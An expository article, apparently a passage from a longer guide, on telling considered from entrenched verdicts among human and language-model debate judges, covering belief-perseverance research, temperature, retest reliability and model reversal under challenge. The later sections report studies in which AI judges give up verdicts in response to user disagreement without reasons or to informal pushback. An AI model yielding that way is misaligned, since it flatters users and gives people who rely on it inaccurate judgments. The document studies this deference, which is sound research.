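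Some of the gap in voting intentions may have existed before the weekend, because the control group was already 0.33 points more conservative on the policy score, which is more than the 0.27 points by which the participants moved overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each participant's vote from their earlier answers and characteristics, and those with middling policy scores still favoured Biden more than the model predicted. If the weekend was responsible, reflection can have lasting effects that repeating the original question would miss. For example, a judge might return to her first opinion of the car ban but follow the city's transport plans more closely than before.

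Fishkin and colleagues argue that the poll serves its purpose even though policy views fade, because it is meant to show what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have properly engaged with both sides. On this argument, the verdict to use is the one judges give soon after their most thorough reflection, and a later reversal counts against it only if the judge has learned something new.

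That position is reasonable for a single decision, such as a city council vote next month. It is less reasonable for a developer who trains an AI system on the verdicts and expects people to rely on the system's advice for years. That developer could ask judges for a third verdict some months after the probe.

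## Telling a considered view from an entrenched one

A judge who supports the car ban after a debate, after further reading and again months later may have reasons that hold up under scrutiny, or she may have made up her mind in the first two minutes. A considered view is a verdict the judge holds because of reasons she has weighed, and would give up if those reasons failed. An entrenched view is a verdict that persists because of a first impression or an earlier commitment, even if the reasons for it fail. Both can produce high repeat agreement and high survival rates, so telling them apart requires other tests.

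### How a poor verdict becomes stable

Suppose the debate opens with a claim that a trial closure halved traffic in the surrounding streets, and the judge starts to lean towards the ban. When the opponent cites another trial in which traffic rose, she looks for faults in it and finds that it lasted only two weeks, though she never asked how long the first trial lasted.

Meanwhile she has reasoned that a ban should reduce traffic because people who can't park will take the bus. This explanation doesn't depend on the trial, so her confidence hardly drops when the opponent shows that the first figure was a misprint. She tells the researcher that she is 80% sure, and three weeks later she would rather not contradict herself.

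Psychologists have studied each of these stages, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that they had chosen these results in advance and at random. Participants understood this, but those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher than those who had "failed". People who had watched the whole procedure also still rated the "successful" participants as more able. Psychologists call this effect belief perseverance.

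A later study, *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), offers a closer parallel to the judge's explanation about buses. Stanford students read two case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in the version half of the students read, and cautious choices in the other version. In the second experiment (60 usable participants), some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers told most of the students that both cases were fictitious before asking what they really believed.

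For one question, students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. Among students who didn't learn that the cases were invented, answers differed by 81 percentage points between the two versions. Among those who did learn this, the gap was 36 points (45% of the original) for students who hadn't written an explanation and 68 points (84%) for those who had. The 84% figure is less certain because nobody in the comparison group had written an explanation, and doing so might have widened that group's gap too.

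Each condition had only ten students, so the exact effect sizes mean little, but explaining had a statistically significant effect overall. The students don't seem to have doubted the correction. One who had read the risk-taking version warned the researchers that nobody would ever believe the opposite.

Justifying a policy position can also make people hold it more strongly. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021) reports three replications, with 306, 405 and 343 people, of a study in which people became less extreme after explaining step by step how a policy would work. In the replications, people realised that they understood the policy less well than they had thought, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. The replications also confirmed that people hold their beliefs more strongly after giving reasons for them. Asking for a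 written justification in a debate study may therefore create some of the stability that researchers later measure in a retest.

### Biased reading of mixed evidence

The judge's uneven treatment of the two traffic trials is an example of biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it agrees with one's existing view. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on this tendency in 1979. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the experiment in detail.

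Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw the result of each study first, then its method and some criticisms. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points more convincing than the other, and opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

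After seeing only the result of the pro-deterrence study, opponents of capital punishment reported moving 0.4 points towards it. After reading the details and criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.9 points against it. The criticisms seem to have given them grounds for dismissing a result that had briefly impressed them. A debate supplies criticisms of both sides, so a judge can find grounds for dismissing whichever side she dislikes.

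Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 4.1 points more convincing than the other, opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing, and both groups again said they had become more extreme. But the brief movement towards the other side did not reappear. Opponents reported a slight shift against capital punishment after seeing the pro-deterrence result alone.

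But people's own reports of how far their views have moved are a poor measure of actual change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after the evidence has found this kind of polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that moderate views sometimes become extreme after mixed evidence, but not often.

The original experiment also had no comparison group, so Guess and Coppock added one. They randomly assigned people to combinations of studies, some entirely for deterrence, some entirely against and some inconclusive. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports 686 participants. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence was about one point higher among people who read two pro-deterrence studies than among people who read two anti-deterrence studies. The difference was almost the same for supporters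 and opponents of capital punishment.

People can therefore rate evidence unfairly and still learn from it. Calling the losing debater's arguments weak doesn't by itself show that judges' verdicts are entrenched. To find out, a researcher has to vary what judges read and check whether their confidence changes accordingly.

Attitudes to capital punishment itself moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the smaller shift may be due to chance. The small shifts could reflect stubbornness, but someone who opposes executions on principle has little reason to care whether they deter anyone. Judges of the car ban could likewise accept new traffic figures and keep their verdict because they care more about clean air.

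Keeping a view can also be the right response to conflicting evidence. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin, who has questioned in her research how strongly people resist evidence, told Hobart and William Smith Colleges that two studies with opposing findings might not change her beliefs.

### Defending answers they never gave

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed in 2012 how easily people give reasons for a moral position they don't hold. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 statements about moral principles or current issues. One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic should be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. A hidden layer of paper on the clipboard then replaced two statements with their opposites, so someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed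 with permitting it.

The researchers asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice.

Some participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to correct the researcher. Later experiments by Strandberg and colleagues (2018) make politeness less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers altered participants' answers about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' opinions on the same issues had shifted towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for those answers.

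A debate judge can therefore write a fluent justification that had nothing to do with how she reached her verdict.

### Pressure to be consistent

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people stick to a position because they have stated it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who act against their beliefs feel uncomfortable and often change the belief to fit what they did. Researchers usually test this by getting people to write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel they chose freely to write it should change their opinion more than those who had little choice.

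The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test of this prediction with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The degree of choice made no significant difference. People who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral, but their own arguments might have persuaded them.

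A belief can also outlast its evidence without consistency pressure. In an earlier study with the same firefighter cases, Anderson and Ross found that beliefs persisted even though participants had not stated them before learning that the cases were invented. A debate study is better off measuring the effect of an early verdict, by including a group that gives its first verdict weeks later, than assuming that the effect is large.

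### Withdrawing a supporting fact

A considered view should weaken when the judge loses one of the reasons for it. To test this, a researcher can randomly divide judges into three groups. One reads the debate without the claim that the trial closure halved traffic. Another reads the claim and keeps it, and the third reads it and then learns that it is false. Suppose average confidence in the ban is 50% in the first group, 70% in the second and 62% in the third. The share of the claim's influence that survives its withdrawal is

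(withdrawn − never seen) / (kept − never seen) = (62 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 60%.

Judges' other reasons to support the ban can't explain the remaining 12 points, because the group that never saw the claim controls for them.

Some of the 12 points may still be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues note that even bad data can prompt someone to think of a real mechanism or remember sound evidence they had overlooked. A judge who read the false traffic claim may have remembered a real closure in another city. To check this, the researcher can tell other judges that traffic doubled, then withdraw that claim too. If people who read opposite claims still disagree after both corrections, as the firefighter students did, the false claims have pushed at least some of them in the wrong direction.

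AI debaters make factual errors, so researchers don't have to invent any. They can check finished transcripts for a false claim that favoured one side and tell judges about the error after their first verdict. Another group of judges reads the transcript with the claim removed.

For an individual judge, the test works best if she has already named the fact that mattered most to her. If the researcher takes that fact away and she is still 80% confident, the researcher can ask what else supports her verdict, though the choice blindness experiments are a reason to be cautious about her answer.

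### Strong reasons and irrelevant ones

Another approach is to compare how judges respond to a strong new reason and to irrelevant material. In the invented results below, two groups of 200 judges look identical on a three-week retest. Half of each group then reads a strong argument against their verdict, and the other half reads an equally long text about the design of the city's road signs.

| | Group A | Group B |
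|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement after three weeks | 85% | 85% |
| Reversed after a strong new reason | 40% | 12% |
| Reversed after irrelevant material | 8% | 10% |
| Difference | 32 points | 2 points |

Reversals after the irrelevant text are rarer than the 15% at the retest because only a few minutes pass between the two answers. The strong reason made judges in group A five times as likely to reverse as the irrelevant text did, but it made almost no difference in group B. With 100 judges reading each text, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reversal rates between the two texts is about 21 to 43 percentage points in group A and −7 to 11 in group B, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between the groups.

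The irrelevant text is necessary because judges can change their verdicts simply in response to being asked to think again. If 40% reversed after the strong argument and 38% after reading about road signs, the request would explain most of the reversals. A good irrelevant text stays close to the topic. In another of Guess and Coppock's experiments, on the American minimum wage, the comparison group watched videos about routine legal requirements instead of arguments for or against an increase.

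On a contested question, however, the researcher shouldn't decide alone which reasons are strong. In the capital punishment experiments, supporters and opponents disagreed about which of two studies was more convincing. It is safer to collect a dozen arguments, have people on both sides rate them, and use only those that even people who reject the conclusion consider strong. Alternatively, the researcher can ask each judge in advance what finding would count heavily against their verdict, and present that finding only if it is true. This holds judges to their own standards, but an evasive judge can name a finding that could never occur.

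### Firm views that rest on reasons

Group B may have reversed so rarely because its judges already knew a lot about car bans. A transport planner who has studied 20 street closures should not abandon her view because of one more argument, which she may have answered years ago. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that people would be unwise to drop a well-supported theory at every challenge.

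Confidence ratings can help here. Suppose the planner is 95% confident in the ban, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and a newcomer is 60% confident, or 1.5 to 1. Both read a survey whose findings would be three times as likely if the ban were a mistake. A reasonable response is to divide the odds by three:

- The planner's odds fall from 19 to about 6.3, so her confidence drops to 86%.
- The newcomer's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, so his confidence drops to 33% and he reverses his verdict.

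Both judges gave the survey the same weight, although only one changed sides. An entrenched judge would have stayed at 95%. If the judges in group B lowered their odds about as much as those in group A, their low reversal rate reflects firm views rather than entrenchment.

The method works poorly near the ends of the scale. Dividing the odds by three lowers a confidence of 99% only to 97%, a change that careless rounding could hide. If the planner has already taken the survey into account, her confidence shouldn't change at all. Asking judges whether they had seen the material before, and what they made of it, helps to identify such cases. Using a fact that nobody could have known, such as traffic counts released that week, helps to avoid them.

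### Asking for a provisional verdict

If the first impression decides the outcome, an early verdict should predict the final one even when the later arguments are important. This is easy to check in debates with several rounds. The debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* ran for three rounds, and in an interactive version the judge could comment or ask questions after each one. A researcher could ask the judge for a provisional verdict and confidence after the first round.

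A high match between provisional and final verdicts can reflect good judging, because debaters often put their best arguments first and a good judge's early opinion will then often be right. To tell whether judges are entrenched, researchers can compare debates whose later rounds add nothing with debates in which a later round contains a decisive rebuttal. Suppose 88% of judges keep their provisional verdict when the later rounds are repetitive. If 86% keep it after a decisive rebuttal of the opening argument, most of them had stopped considering new arguments. If only 60% keep it, the later rounds still affected verdicts. Reading-comprehension questions suit this test because a quote from the hidden passage can settle whether the rebuttal was decisive.

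Carro and colleagues recorded judges' first verdicts before the debate began, which was too early for this test. Judges who started with less confidence improved their accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Giving a provisional verdict might itself commit judges to it, so only a random half of them should give one. If the two halves reach different final verdicts, asking early has changed the result.

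### Restating the other side and considering the opposite

A judge who has weighed both cases should be able to explain the one she rejected. The researcher asks her to write the best argument against her verdict in about 100 words, as supporters of the other side would put it. People who hold that position then read her version alongside versions by their own side, without knowing who wrote which, and try to pick out those written by outsiders. If they do no better than the 50% they would get by guessing, she has described their view as well as they do. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar exercise in 2011 and called it the ideological Turing test.

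This test requires no agreement about which side is right. But it measures understanding, and a clever partisan can fully understand an argument without having considered it with an open mind. Good writers will also score better than poor ones. A failure is more informative than a success, provided that the judge has just reread the debate and had enough time to write.

The last test is whether a judge applies the same standards to both sides. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people the same kind of mixed evidence on capital punishment. They told some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced biased assimilation more than the first.

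A debate researcher can give each of these two instructions to a random half of the judges before asking for a second verdict. If 25% reverse their verdict after considering the opposite and 15% do so after the appeal to fairness, at least some of the first verdicts probably depended on a double standard. The judge in the opening example might realise that she had rejected one trial for being short without checking the length of the other.

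A small difference is harder to interpret, because the judges may have been even-handed from the start or the instruction may not have worked. In the study of philosophers, asking people to think of arguments on both sides did not reduce order effects.

### When judges have forgotten their evidence

People often keep a belief after forgetting why they hold it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of a woman who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a reliable newspaper. She has forgotten where she learned this, but it still seems reasonable for her to believe it. The same goes for a debate judge who remembers her verdict but not the traffic figures behind it, so a test that treats her failure to recall them as proof of entrenchment would be unfair.

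Forgetting also complicates the withdrawal of a fact. The philosopher Gilbert Harman discussed the experiments on discredited evidence in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that people don't keep track of what originally supported their beliefs, because doing so would put an enormous burden on memory. In his view, people should drop a belief when they realise that all their reasons for it were bad, but the participants may not have realised that their beliefs depended on the invented evidence. On this account their mistake was understandable, although their beliefs were still wrong.

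A debate study can avoid this problem by letting judges reread the transcript, or their own written reasons, before the test. If a judge sees that she based her verdict on the traffic figure, learns that the figure is false and still doesn't lower her confidence, forgetting can't explain her confidence.

The tests differ in how exposed they are to these objections.

| Test | Does someone have to rank the reasons? | Could an informed, firm judge look entrenched? | Does forgetting distort the result? |
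|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a fact | No | Unlikely, given a group that never saw it | Yes, unless judges reread first |
| Strong reason or irrelevant text | Yes | Yes, unless the researcher compares odds | Very little |
| Provisional verdict | Yes, to identify a decisive rebuttal | Yes, if she knew the rebuttal already | No |
| Restate the other side | No | No | Yes, unless judges reread first |
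| Consider the opposite | No | Yes, if she was already even-handed | Yes, unless judges reread first |

A researcher with time for only two of these tests could reasonably withdraw a fact and then ask the judge for the other side's best argument, both after she has reread the debate. The first test checks whether her confidence depends on her reasons, and the second checks whether she understands the opposing view. Either test can change her verdict, so the ordinary retest should come first.

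### Debriefing after deception

Some versions of these tests involve deceiving participants, for instance by inventing a traffic figure or secretly altering an answer. The American Psychological Association's 1982 principle on debriefing, which Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces, requires researchers to try to remove any misconceptions afterwards. If they have good grounds for delaying this, they take on a special responsibility to prevent harm in the meantime.

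Experiments on belief perseverance show that announcing the truth may not be enough to correct a false belief. Ross and colleagues found that participants' false impressions of their own ability largely survived a standard debriefing. A "process" debriefing, in which the researchers also explained how such impressions persist, generally removed them. Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* recommends first asking participants gently what they suspected, then gradually explaining the deception and its purpose.

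After a debate on the car ban, the researcher could tell judges which figure was invented, explain that people often go on believing such claims, and ask them to think of reasons why traffic might have gone the other way. A few days later, the researcher can ask these judges what they believe about traffic and compare their answers with those of judges who never saw the figure. Setting the debate in a fictional city also helps, because any false belief that remains is then less likely to influence anyone's vote.

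## Measuring stability when the judge is a language model

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge because it can read thousands of transcripts in the time a person needs for a few. Researchers can retest a model too, but some tests designed for people measure nothing when the judge is a model, and others measure something different.

### No memory between conversations

Suppose a model reads the debate about the car ban and decides in favour. If the researcher asks again in a new conversation, the model has no record of its first verdict and works out an answer from the same text again. Waiting a month makes no difference unless the company that runs the model has changed it in the meantime. Because the model retains nothing from the debate once the conversation ends, there is no durability to measure, and the three-week gap, the renamed debaters and the extra questions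 in the human protocol are unnecessary.

The same model can judge the debate without the claim about the trial closure, with the claim, and with the claim followed by a correction, each time in a fresh conversation. A human study needs separate groups for this, because a person who has read the traffic counts can't then judge the debate as if they hadn't. Since one model judges every version, differences between judges can't affect the result.

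A reflection probe for a model has to do more than let time pass. The researcher can let the model reason at greater length before answering, add documents to the transcript, or continue the original conversation and challenge the verdict. The first two probes work in a fresh conversation. In the third, the model reads its first verdict and a message from someone who disagrees with it, and either could affect the second verdict regardless of how good the arguments are.

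### What temperature does to repeat agreement

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the model uses the probabilities as they stand, at lower temperatures it favours the likelier words more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest. For a one-word verdict with two options,

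odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

A model that supports the car ban 70% of the time at temperature 1 will support it about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and always at 0. Two runs will agree 58% of the time at temperature 1, 74% at 0.5 and 100% at 0, although the model's underlying leaning is the same throughout. Runs at temperature 0 can therefore always agree even when the model is almost evenly split. This calculation is only approximate for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because randomness also enters through the reasoning.

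Even at temperature 0, runs sometimes differ slightly, partly because of tiny rounding differences in how servers process requests. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that models gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

### A procedure for testing a model judge

1. Record the exact model version, instructions, temperature and reasoning setting. Start a new conversation for every verdict, and turn off caching, which returns a stored answer when the same request arrives twice.
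2. Collect about ten verdicts on each debate at the temperature that the training or evaluation will use, and at least three at temperature 0.
3. Swap the order of the speakers, and separately the order of the answer options.
4. Reword the question and the instructions in several ways that people have checked for equivalent meaning.
5. Add further reading or allow more reasoning, still in fresh conversations.
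6. Return to the original conversations and challenge the verdicts.
7. Keep a fixed set of debates and run it again whenever the model changes, and every month or so even if its name stays the same.

As with human judges, the reversals after each change need comparing with those under plain repetition.

Rewording is the hardest step to get right because it can change the question. For example, changing a proposal to "ban private cars" from the centre into one to make it "car-free" could extend the ban to taxis. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine models by researchers at Meta, avoided paraphrases for this reason and added 64 random characters to the instructions instead. That tests whether meaningless text affects the verdict, but not whether phrasing does, so it is worth testing both random characters and paraphrases.

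The last step matters because companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. Norman and colleagues warn about this and describe their own results as a snapshot, since they collected them within five weeks. To measure the effect of an update, a researcher can compare how often the old and new versions disagree with how often each disagrees with itself:

version effect = reversals between versions − average reversals within versions.

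Suppose the old version supports the car ban in 90% of runs and the new one in 60%. Their verdicts will differ from each other 42% of the time. Two runs of the old version differ 18% of the time and two runs of the new one 48%, which averages 33%. The version effect is the difference between 42% and 33%, which is only 9 points even though support fell by 30. The effect always equals the square of the change in probability (0.3² = 0.09), so comparing the share of runs that favour each answer is better than counting reversals. At temperature 0 the same update would leave the verdict unchanged, since both versions lean in favour.

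### How often models repeat their verdicts

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of repeatability, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They retested 16 of the models at temperature 0, with three to five runs per item. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average retest reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench, where models judge which of two chatbot conversations people preferred, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct.

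Two of the most repeatable models also had the strongest position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992, but the rate at which it chose the answer in first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away from an even split, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced.

Swapping the order of the two answers also revealed differences in difficulty that repeating the same comparison mostly did not. The typical model reversed 9% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so these figures may not apply to judges that use it.

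Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports a similar gap between consistency and quality in a small study. Two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. All three scores were identical for 97.3% of answers with the first model and 92.3% with the second. But the models' scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average ratings of nine people. The people agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so vague human standards probably don't explain the low correlations. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. The study shows that a judge can repeat its mistakes almost exactly, but both judges are small and old by current standards, and the answers came from an even weaker model, so the correlations are weak evidence about stronger judges.

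Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much lower repeatability. They ran three openly available models three times each on the same material and measured agreement with a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. On MT-Bench, the models scored between 0.27 and 0.56. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time, so two runs agreed at most 74% of the time on average.

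Norman and colleagues also used MT-Bench, so the task can't explain why their results differ from these. The main reason is probably temperature, because Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on. The models differed too, and some of the newer ones may have clearer preferences. The task does explain some of the variation within *Rating Roulette*, where the same three models scored higher, between 0.33 and 0.79, when deciding whether a summary was factually consistent with an article. Choosing the better conversation is more a matter of taste, and judging the car ban debate is closer to that than to checking a summary.

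Developers probably do better to keep a judge's randomness and average over it than to remove it by setting the temperature to 0. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned sampling off on the summary task, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points for all three models. Taking the majority verdict of three runs with sampling on raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. These gains are modest, but repeated runs also show how close each decision was.

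### Verdicts under challenge

A model that gives the same verdict each time it is asked may still reverse it when someone disagrees. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two AI responses to each of 100 prompts, at temperature 0. Only 2 of the 200 verdicts changed when the models were asked again, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. But when a follow-up message argued for the response they had rejected, the models reversed their verdict 49% of the time.

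In a second version, the researchers chose which response each message favoured without regard to the model's verdict, so about half of the messages supported that verdict. The models reversed 19.4% of their verdicts. If the arguments had persuaded them, the challenge should have raised the share of final verdicts on the side the message favoured. That share was 51.3% after the neutral request and 49.4% after the challenge. These figures imply that the models reversed about 18% of the verdicts that the message opposed and 21% of those that it supported. The models seem to have responded more to having the matter raised again than to what the message argued.

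That 18% is also far below the 49% in the first version, though both rates are for messages that opposed the model's own verdict. The two versions presumably differed in some other way, so neither figure reliably estimates how often models give in.

*Jagged Judges* is a broader study, testing nine models from four companies on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or whether an AI wrote it. Repetition, random characters and reordered arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers then challenged each verdict up to ten times, either with one of four kinds of scripted message or with messages that another language model adapted to the conversation.

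| Type of answer | Challenge | Changed after one challenge | Changed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Scripted, four kinds | 14–32% | 24–44% |
| Two options | Adapted by another model | 31% | 55% |
| Five-point scale | Scripted, four kinds | 0.5–22% | 10–40% |
| Five-point scale | Adapted by another model | 10% | 45% |

On the five-point scale, only shifts of at least two points counted as changes, which partly explains the lower rates. The higher range in the study's abstract, 25% to 71%, matches the results for the most effective scripted message on individual two-option tasks.

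Models that gave consistent verdicts when a question was repeated did not reliably keep them when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts under repetition and reordering, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44% under sustained pressure. After a single scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 7%. The items were deliberately difficult, and on an ordinary sample from one of the tasks, the rates under scripted challenges were 5 to 13 percentage points lower. There was no human comparison group, so it is unknown whether people would have changed fewer verdicts in response to the same messages.

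A model's stated confidence doesn't seem to identify the fragile verdicts. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, it was never below 70 out of 100, even for verdicts the model later reversed. Disagreement between models is more useful. *Jagged Judges* found that the size of the majority among the nine models, before any challenge, had an average absolute correlation of 0.59 with how often an item's verdict changed. The figure for one model's consistency across repeated runs was 0.42. Dutta and Moharir's two judges reversed 43% of their verdicts where they had initially agreed and 75% where they had initially disagreed, though the second figure comes from only 17 pairs. A researcher collecting ten verdicts on the car ban might therefore learn more from using several different models than from running one model ten times.

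### Panels of models

Models also change their verdicts when other models disagree. Carro and colleagues, who had found that discussion between human judges left accuracy almost unchanged, ran similar discussions in panels of three or seven language models. The members of each panel read a debate, gave their verdicts, exchanged arguments for two rounds, and then decided again. To make sure that members disagreed, the researchers instructed some to start from a true belief about the general topic and others from a false one.

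In panels of three copies of the same model, members who were in the minority after the debate changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for members of the majority. Requiring the panel to reach a consensus changed these rates to 53.8% and 5.1%, and lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. A developer could not tell from a unanimous verdict that one of the three members had initially disagreed.

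In panels of seven copies of one model, minority members who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-member panels from 58% to 64% and slightly lowered that of the single-model panels. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, so another copy's argument may add little information beyond how that copy voted.

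The researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different demographic backgrounds to imitate, so it isn't clear that the variety of models made the difference. In addition, the instructions told each member to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A member that switched may therefore have been balancing two instructions rather than changing its mind. Even so, these panels are the closest evidence on debate verdicts, because the other studies of challenges and repetition described here didn't use debates.

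### Open-mindedness or deference?

A high reversal rate isn't bad in itself, since a judge that never changes its verdict under challenge would fail the tests for a considered view. But a judge should change its wrong verdicts more readily than its right ones. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured this difference on multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each of eight models, they paired the model's own answer with a conflicting answer and its reasoning from another model, and arranged for the model's own answer to be right about half the time.

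The models accepted the conflicting argument 56.1% of the time when a user sent it as a follow-up message, but chose it 43.6% of the time when they saw both arguments side by side in a new conversation. The wording was identical, so the difference of 12.5 percentage points is a rough measure of deference to the user. Seven of the eight models favored the argument more often when it came as a follow-up, while GPT-4o mini favored it less often.

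Both formats changed more wrong answers than right ones. Whether that improves accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, w the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and r the share of right answers that it abandons,

change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar.

The challenge helps only if a is below w / (w + r). Applying this to the published rates gives the following break-even points.

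| Study and format | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Khashabi, side by side | 56% | 31% | 64% |
| Kim and Khashabi, follow-up with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 59% |
| Kim and Khashabi, informal follow-up with no reasoning | 93% | 76% | 55% |
| Dutta and Moharir, message against the verdict | 54% | 45% | 55% |

A model that is right half the time would gain about 11 points from follow-ups with full reasoning, while one that is right 80% of the time would lose about 23. This helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. Kim and Khashabi's models started at about 50%, so challenges improved their answers. Dutta and Moharir's models initially matched human preferences 68% of the time, so challenges did harm, and 64% of the reversals on labelled pairs were for the worse.

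The same reasoning applies to the finding in *Jagged Judges* that 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted challenges, and 70% under adapted ones, moved away from the correct label. If a judge is right 70% of the time and changes verdicts at random, 70% of the changes will be for the worse, so these figures alone don't show that the models were worse than random at deciding when to yield. Researchers should therefore report separate rates of change for right and wrong first verdicts.

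These rates also show that a model's verdict is only slightly more likely to match human preferences if it survives a challenge. About 72% of the verdicts that Dutta and Moharir's models kept would have matched, up from 68% of all first verdicts. In the study of COVID-19 claims, the corresponding rise among people was 14 points.

These results show some signs of open-mindedness. Kim and Khashabi had another language model grade the reasoning in 319 of the exchanges on a 25-point scale. On average, the opposing argument scored 0.9 points higher than the model's own when the model gave way, and 2.6 points lower when it held firm. However, tone alone can evidently matter more than the presence of an argument. Models accepted the informal follow-up with no reasoning 84.5% of the time, more often than they accepted a complete argument, while a formally phrased message that also gave no reasoning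 succeeded only 24.1% of the time.

The car ban question has no answer key, so a researcher can't count corrections. The researcher can instead compare the effects of strong reasons and irrelevant ones, as with human judges, with a few additions. In the invented results below, two models each judge 200 debates on contested questions and then receive one of four messages. Because the models have no memory of other conversations, the researcher can return to the same first verdict four times and send a different message each time.

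| Message after the verdict | Model A reverses | Model B reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to answer again | 1% | 1% |
| Disagreement without reasons | 24% | 3% |
| Strong argument against the verdict | 43% | 22% |
| Strong argument for the verdict | 12% | 1% |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives a deference score of 23 points for model A and 2 for model B. Subtracting the second from the third gives a score for responsiveness to reasons, which is 19 for both models. A researcher who looked only at the third row would conclude that model A was about twice as open-minded as model B. The last row is a further check, since a judge that abandons its verdict after hearing an argument for that verdict is reacting to being questioned.

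Model B is the better judge on these figures, but a developer who has only model A can still use it. Model A's deference comes from the conversation, so the developer can give it the transcript and the strong argument in a new conversation, with no earlier verdict and no user who disagrees, and use the verdict it gives there.
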